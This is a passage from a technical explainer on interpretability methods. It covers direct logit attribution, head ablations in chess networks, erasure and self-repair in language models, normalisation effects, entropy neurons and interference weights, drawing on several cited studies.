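*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the logit lens to Leela and found that the network often had the right solution to a puzzle in an intermediate layer but played a different move. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP layer must have overridden it.

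Litman got more direct evidence by ablating the heads of block 5 one at a time on 100 forks. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head changed it by at most 0.14. Without head 5, the network no longer ranked the fork first in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head. Part of head 5's attention also followed the pattern of a knight's move.

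At this stage, both correlational and causal evidence suggested that the head detected forks. But Litman pointed out at the end of the second post that all the forks were knight moves. Removing a head that raised the logit of every knight move would also have lowered the fork's logit, and could have let another piece's move take first place, as happens with head A in the example.

### The same head on other moves

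Litman next removed the head in positions where a pawn, not a knight, forked the king and queen. The fork's logit changed by only +0.10 on average over 250 positions, so the head does not detect forks in general.

Other knight moves showed what it does respond to. Litman sorted them by whether they were good or bad and whether they made a serious threat, leaving out captures, checks and blunders. A move counted as good if it was the network's first choice, and as bad if it ranked far down the network's list and had a probability of at most 2%. Quiet moves attacked nothing new, and another group made empty threats, such as attacks on well-defended pieces or on pieces that could move away.

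| Move | Change in its logit without the head |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.94 |
| Good knight move with a threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move with a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |
| Empty threat to a pawn | −0.11 |
| Empty threat to a bishop | −0.01 |
| Empty threat to a rook | +0.13 |
| Empty threat to a queen | +0.56 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |

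A negative number means the head had been raising the move's logit, and a positive number means it had been lowering the logit. The head raises the logits of good knight moves, especially those that make real threats, and lowers the logits of pointless ones. It also lowers the logits of moves that make empty threats against a queen, so attacking a valuable piece is not enough for the head to raise a move's logit. Litman renamed it a "knight move auditor" and concluded that its most distinctive role is suppressing pointless knight moves.

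The new name fits the evidence, but the emphasis on suppression is more debatable because the head's largest effect by far is still its support for forks. Pointless knight moves are much more common than forks, so suppression may well account for more of the head's total effect over a whole game, though Litman did not measure this.

Dividing moves into good and bad by the network's own ranking also introduces a bias. If a head raises some moves and lowers others at random, the raised moves are more likely to rank first and the lowered ones more likely to rank near the bottom. Some of the difference between −0.67 and +0.78 would therefore appear even if the head's effect were unrelated to move quality. Ranking the moves with an independent chess program would remove this bias. It affects the results for empty threats less, because Litman chose those moves by what they attacked.

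Removing the head had a large causal effect on the chosen move, but this did not show what the head distinguishes. The fork's loss of 2.94 could have come from a head that promotes forks, checks, strong moves or any knight move. Each comparison ruled out some of these possibilities, and only the comparison with bad knight moves showed that the head also suppresses moves.

Comparing the fork with a quiet move by the same knight would not have been enough either. Going by the averages in the table, removing the head would reduce the fork's lead over a pointless knight move by about 2.94 + 0.78 = 3.72, but removing a fork detector would also cause a large drop. The comparison would rule out a head that raises all knight moves equally, but pawn forks and ordinary good knight moves were needed to show that the head isn't specific to forks. Those came from other positions, so they served the same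 purpose as the matched prompts in the study of GPT-2's name task.

### How far the result reaches

The three posts cover only the smallest Maia-3 and only strong play. Litman (2026) later studied the 23-million-parameter version at ratings from 700 to 2,500 in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. For each move, Litman removed the heads one at a time, measured the size of the change in the move's logit, and averaged the heads' depths, weighted by these sizes.

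As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, this average moved 0.85 blocks deeper for knight forks and 0.34 blocks deeper for the network's best other move in the same positions. About 40% of the shift for forks was therefore not specific to them, and subtracting it leaves 0.51 blocks. Even moves that gave away a piece depended on deeper heads at higher ratings. This study compared different moves on the same board, which removes differences between positions that could have affected the earlier comparisons.

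The larger network also has a head in block 5 whose attention follows the knight's move. This head and one in block 7 together accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at a rating of 2,500. Litman has not yet reported whether either head suppresses pointless moves. The average depth can't show this, because it counts a head the same way whether the head raises or lowers a move's logit.

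All of these measurements use the logit of one move at a time, and a change in a single logit may include a term shared by all moves. This makes Litman's justification, that a move's logit "has meaning independent of the status of alternative moves", doubtful. In the earlier posts, the result for pawn forks suggests that removing the head did not just shift all logits together, but pawn forks are only one kind of move. Recording the change for every legal move in each position would settle the question without extra runs, because each run of the network already produces all 4,352 logits.

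An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much one can miss by looking at a single logit. Leela could have checkmated by capturing on h7 with its queen, but it ranked a pawn capture slightly higher. Lin and colleagues removed a feature that detects Leela's own pawn on g2.

| Move | Logit before | Logit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on h7, checkmate | 2.04 | 3.53 | +1.49 |
| Pawn takes on g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 | −3.05 |
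| Queen takes on d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | −4.19 |

The probability of the checkmate rose from 28.8% to 90.6%, mostly because the logits of the other two moves fell. Both queen moves start from the same square, so the difference between their logits has the form f · (t₁ − t₂). This difference grew from 0.09 to 5.77, an increase nearly four times the rise in the checkmate's own logit.

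## When a contribution is not a causal effect

Even with a well-chosen contrast, direct logit attribution doesn't measure how the output would change if a component were removed. Later components may cancel what it wrote to the residual stream, or they may behave differently once it is gone.

### An early head that later heads erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of the first problem in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers of eight heads. They measured how much of each component's write is still present later in the network. If b is the write and x is the residual stream at a later point, the share that remains is

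x · b / ‖b‖²

This share equals 1 if the whole write is still there and 0 if nothing is left along its direction. On 300 samples of training text, the share for head 0.2 stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2 added their writes, the median share was 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of its write.

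To test whether the six heads do this in response to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's write from the vectors that the six heads copy information from, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The remaining share rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so the six heads read the write and add its negative. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of such erasure and suggested that it makes room for other information.

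Janiak and colleagues then measured how much the write and its erasure cancel in direct logit attribution. At each position in 30 samples, they took the model's two most likely tokens and calculated contributions to the difference between their logits, which is the runner-up contrast. For the six later heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on head 0.2. The later heads' contributions had a correlation of −0.70 with head 0.2's, and on average they offset 0.61 of each logit that head 0.2 contributed.

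Suppose head 0.2 contributes 1.0 to a logit difference, and later heads respond by erasing part of its output, which contributes −0.6. Removing head 0.2 also removes this response, so the difference falls by only 0.4. Removing only the response raises the difference by 0.6. The direct contributions therefore match the effect of removing the later heads' response but overstate the effect of removing head 0.2.

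Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors align with head 0.2's output, and built a prompt around each of four of them.

| Prompt | Top token | Runner-up | Model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class, up to the first "def" | "__" | "get" | 3.02 |
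| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

Head 0.2 made a sizeable contribution to each difference. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, the contribution barely changed. The head contributed more to the logit for "bottom" than to the logit for "top" even when the text had nothing to do with cupboards. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other high-scoring heads.

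This shows that head 0.2's score does not depend on the prompt. Comparing matched prompts would have shown this too, as it did for the layer-0 credit in GPT-2 small. Erasure is harder to deal with. If a head wrote different things on two prompts and later heads removed 90% of each write, neither contrasting outputs nor contrasting prompts would reduce the head's score.

GELU-4L is tiny, and the finding concerns one head. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version in much larger models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers wrote in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the writes are of equal length, each layer removes about a fifth of what the previous one wrote. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern.

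Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether one layer's write causes the next layer to oppose it. They multiplied the write by factors between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it, and the next layer's opposition rose roughly in proportion. However, they compared whole writes, not contributions to logits, and the pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where direct contributions tend to be small. It is therefore unclear how much erasure distorts a typical attribution in these models.

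### What later layers do after a removal

Removing a component and running the rest of the model gives the component's total effect. In a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the removal also deprives later layers of information.

They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each of the 32 layers, they calculated the attention layer's direct contribution to the mean-centred logit of the most likely token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output from 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution.

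To find out why, they recalculated the contributions of all later layers after each removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They called this the *Hydra effect*. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the removal.

Two rules show why we can't learn any of this from the direct contribution. Suppose one component contributes u to a logit and a later one contributes f.

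- With erasure, f is always the negative of whatever the first component contributed. The total is 0 with or without the first component.
- With a backup, f is 0 while the first component works and u when it doesn't. The total is u either way.

In both cases, the first component has a direct contribution of u and a total effect of zero. In the first case, what it wrote never reached the output. In the second case, it produced the output, but the network had a replacement for it.

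Chinchilla showed a mixture of the two. The compensation was closest to proportional for attention layer 23, whose direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers that erased less. In the middle of the network, the later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues also ruled out an early explanation, that models learn to compensate because of *dropout* (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), since their model was trained without it.

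Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads. They also used ordinary text instead of factual prompts, with up to a million tokens per model. Their measure of *self-repair* is

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributed 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The logits are again mean-centred.

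Many late heads in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head that had been raising the correct token's logit made that logit rise. For some heads in Pythia-410M, including one with large direct contributions, the head's contribution on a given token barely predicted the effect of removing the head on that token.

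Part of the repair came from a few neurons that had been erasing what the head wrote. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But which neurons helped most varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no last-layer neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

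### Standing opposition and dormant backups

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that conclusion. They argue that components which seem to compensate for a removal were already opposing the removed signal, and that removing it only ends that opposition.

They tested this on statements that four chat models had to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of the signal in these neurons. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at 0 they don't distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have their values from a matched statement with the opposite answer. For another component further on, the contribution E to the difference between the two verdicts' logits followed a straight line:

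E = k + γλ

where k and γ are constants for that component. If γ is negative, the component supports the right verdict more as the signal weakens. One such neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from lowering the difference by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the signal weakened and then reversed.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. That proportion is weak evidence about networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components that raise or lower words for truth and falsity. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence that much self-repair is a gradual response rather than a switch that turns on after damage.

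An ordinary attribution would not necessarily reveal this response, however. If k = 3 and γ = −3, a component contributes nothing at λ = 1 but 3 at λ = 0. The same straight line can therefore describe both a component that opposes the signal throughout and one that appears inactive until the signal is gone.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied inactive components of this kind on the name task. Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers changed the logit difference between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

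Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for each component in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because both can have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when removed alone. They instead measure the effect of removing each head with and without the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect increases when the name movers are absent. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

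Direct attribution did even better when Gong and colleagues used it in the same way, scoring 97% when they ranked heads by how much their contribution to the logit difference changed after the removal. The comparison favors this method because researchers had originally identified the backups in much the same way, but it shows that attribution can detect self-repair when run before and after an intervention.

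Backups may also respond to more than the missing write. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten *retrieval heads*, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it. But when the researchers deleted the retrieval heads' writes only from the backups' inputs, the backups did not contribute more. Their response must therefore depend on other components that also responded to the loss.

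### The scale that divides every write

Even if no later component reacts, removing a write changes the scale s by which the final normalisation divides all the others.

Let L be an output's logit without the constant from the biases, and C one component's raw contribution to it. Without the component, the remaining contributions add up to L − C at the old scale. If the new scale is s′, the logit becomes (s/s′)(L − C), and the fall in the logit is

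L − (s/s′)(L − C) = C − (s/s′ − 1)(L − C)

Frozen normalisation gives only the first term, C. The second term is the error, which is zero when s′ = s and grows with the total contribution of the *other* components. The same formula holds for a logit difference if L is the total difference and C is the component's contribution to it.

The three-action example kept the scale fixed. If its network used RMSNorm with the same gain for every entry, removing the MLP's write would shrink the scale by a factor of 2.63.

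| MLP's write | Scale | Forward | Right | Left | Probability of forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Original | 15.7 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 0.54 |
| Removed | Frozen | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Removed | Recalculated | 9.5 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.79 |

The MLP's write is long mostly because of the component that produces its shared term. This length increases the scale, which narrows the gaps between the logits. A contrast correctly removes the shared term from the direct contribution, but this also hides the component's effect on the scale.

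Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling causes some of the self-repair in real models. They looked at one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Replacing its output with its output on other text reduced the scale on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zeros reduced the scale on all of them. A head that contributes strongly tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so the stream gets shorter without it. Dividing by the smaller scale then enlarges the remaining logits.

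In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, on average, in many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap the share on each token between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. They altered only one or two neurons and gave them values from a closely matched prompt, which probably changes the length of the stream much less.

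### GPT-2 without normalisation

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from freezing the scale, and also removed its cause by replacing the varying scale in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed average. They did this one LayerNorm at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement. The process took 300 training steps for the smallest GPT-2 and 800 for the largest.

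A head's true direct effect on the correct token's logit is how much that logit changes when the head's write is subtracted from the final residual stream and the normalisation is recalculated. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the average error of the frozen contribution was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. After further training with LayerNorm still in place, the error was 58%. With LayerNorm removed, it was zero, as it must be when the scale is a constant.

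The 49% error may be a poor guide to the error in a logit difference, because Baroni and colleagues used one token's logit without subtracting a rival's. Suppose removing a head raises s/s′ to 1.02 and the head's frozen contribution is 0.5. If the total logit difference is 3, the true effect is 0.5 − 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.45, which is close to the frozen value. But if the target is a raw logit of −100, which is typical for GPT-2, the true effect is 0.5 + 0.02 × 100.5 = 2.51. Most of that error would be shared with the other tokens, so it would cancel in a contrast. A contrast can therefore reduce the error from frozen normalisation considerably, though not to zero.

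On filtered text, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by only 0.03 for the largest GPT-2 and by 0.08 to 0.10 for the others. On unfiltered text, the largest model's median loss stayed near 1, but its average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because the model had become extremely overconfident on a few passages.

The models without LayerNorm also differ somewhat internally from the originals. In the originals, the vector at the first token grows far longer than the others, and 55% of heads give that token at least 30% of their attention. In the new models, that vector stays about as long as the rest, and the share of such heads falls to 45%. An exact attribution for a new model may therefore not describe the original.

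Removing LayerNorm also did not help to predict total effects. Baroni and colleagues tested *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the result of an intervention without carrying it out. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but on name prompts it was no more accurate in the GPT-2 small without LayerNorm than in the original. Total effects also pass through the attention and MLP layers, which are nonlinear too.

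### Neurons that change only the confidence

Some neurons influence the output almost entirely through the scale. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied *entropy neurons*, which sit in the last MLP layer and have large output vectors that barely affect any logit directly. Training normally penalises large weights, so a model would be unlikely to keep such large vectors if they did nothing.

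In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to nearly zero, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these directions. Their writes lengthen the residual stream vector, which increases the scale that the final LayerNorm divides by and shrinks all the logits together.

If an entropy neuron raises the scale by 10%, a logit difference of 4 shrinks to about 3.6, and the odds of the first token over the second fall from 55 to 38, but the order of the tokens stays the same. To raise the scale by 10%, a write at right angles to the rest of the stream must be about 46% as long as the rest of the stream, so these neurons need large output vectors.

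Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons with their averages, on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss with the scale free to change and again with it frozen. For the random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

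Direct logit attribution gives an entropy neuron a score near zero whichever rival token one chooses. That score is correct as an explanation of why one token beat another, because the neuron doesn't change their order, but it is wrong about how far ahead the winner was, since the neuron may have halved the gap.

Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by comparing GPT-2 medium with a version without LayerNorm. Replacing the activations of the three strongest such neurons with their averages increased the loss in the original but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also more confident, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. One reason may be that these neurons no longer have an effect, though Baroni and colleagues suspect there are others.

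### A sum of terms that depend on one another

Hewitt raises a more basic objection in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Researchers often justify methods like the logit lens by saying that the residual stream is linear. It is indeed a sum of writes, but each write depends on the earlier ones. If one adds a vector v after the first q writes, the final stream is not the old sum plus v but

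c₁ + … + c_q + v + c′_{q+1} + … + c′ₙ

where every later write may have changed. The equation holds, but it doesn't predict the result of the intervention, because one has to run the model to find the new writes.

Hewitt adds that one can write the final state of any layered network as such a sum. In a network whose layers replace the previous vector instead of adding to it, the final state is 1 times the last layer's output plus 0 times every other layer's, which is exact but uninformative.

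The usual reply is that direct logit attribution measures direct effects in one run and doesn't predict interventions. For direct effects, only the last step, from the final residual stream to the logits, has to be linear. Hewitt accepts that this step is linear apart from the softmax. McGrath and colleagues also show that, with the scale held fixed, a component's raw contribution equals its direct effect, which is how much the logit falls when one sets the component's write to zero and keeps every other write unchanged.

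The reply is correct, but no input to the network would produce a run in which one write disappears and all the later ones stay the same. And in Hewitt's network without addition, the same calculation would attribute every logit to the last layer. Attribution is informative in a transformer because many early writes survive to the end and some components act mainly on the output. Both depend on the trained model, so researchers have to check them by experiment, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers. An experiment on the chosen output alone isn't enough, as the Maia-3 ablations showed.

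### An exact sum with a useless term

In a model with no normalisation and no later layers to react, contributions would be exact, but some could still be accidents of training. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied such a model at Anthropic, with one layer, four heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no biases.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting "E" after "IN". Each logit is the sum of three parts, from the current token and its position, from attention and from the MLP layer. The first part is highest for " Mrs", the attention part for "ely" and the MLP part for "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three parts are fairly high for it.

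Of all output tokens, the token "IN" on its own contributes most to "utions". The contribution is the dot product of two fixed vectors, so it is the same in every text. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the contribution has any influence, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the model having to fit the relations among thousands of tokens into a residual stream of 256 entries, so that some pairs of vectors that should not overlap do. They call such connections *interference weights*.

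To find connections that matter, they measured each one's *effectiveness*, which estimates how much the model's probabilities would change without it. For a connection to the logits, this is

½ × the average over texts of Var_p(a)

where a lists what the connection adds to each logit, and Var_p is the variance across tokens with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the variance, so the measure ignores the shared term. It also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. A connection that adds 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.00001, while one that adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08.

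By this measure, the connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times weaker than the strongest connections from "IN", which led to plausible endings in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01.

Effectiveness doesn't show whether a connection improves the predictions, so Turner and colleagues also measured *helpfulness*, the average rise in loss when they removed the connection. The most effective connections were nearly all helpful, but moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful connections. Size alone was a much worse guide to helpfulness, but for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections led to pieces of Chinese characters and were among the most helpful.

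Contrasting "E" with the runner-up would keep "utions" out of the explanation of "E", because other parts of the model had already made "utions" unlikely. But it could not show whether a connection that favoured "E" over its closest rival was generally useful or just happened to help in this case. Turner and colleagues found that a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they needed up to a billion tokens of text to tell which it did more often.
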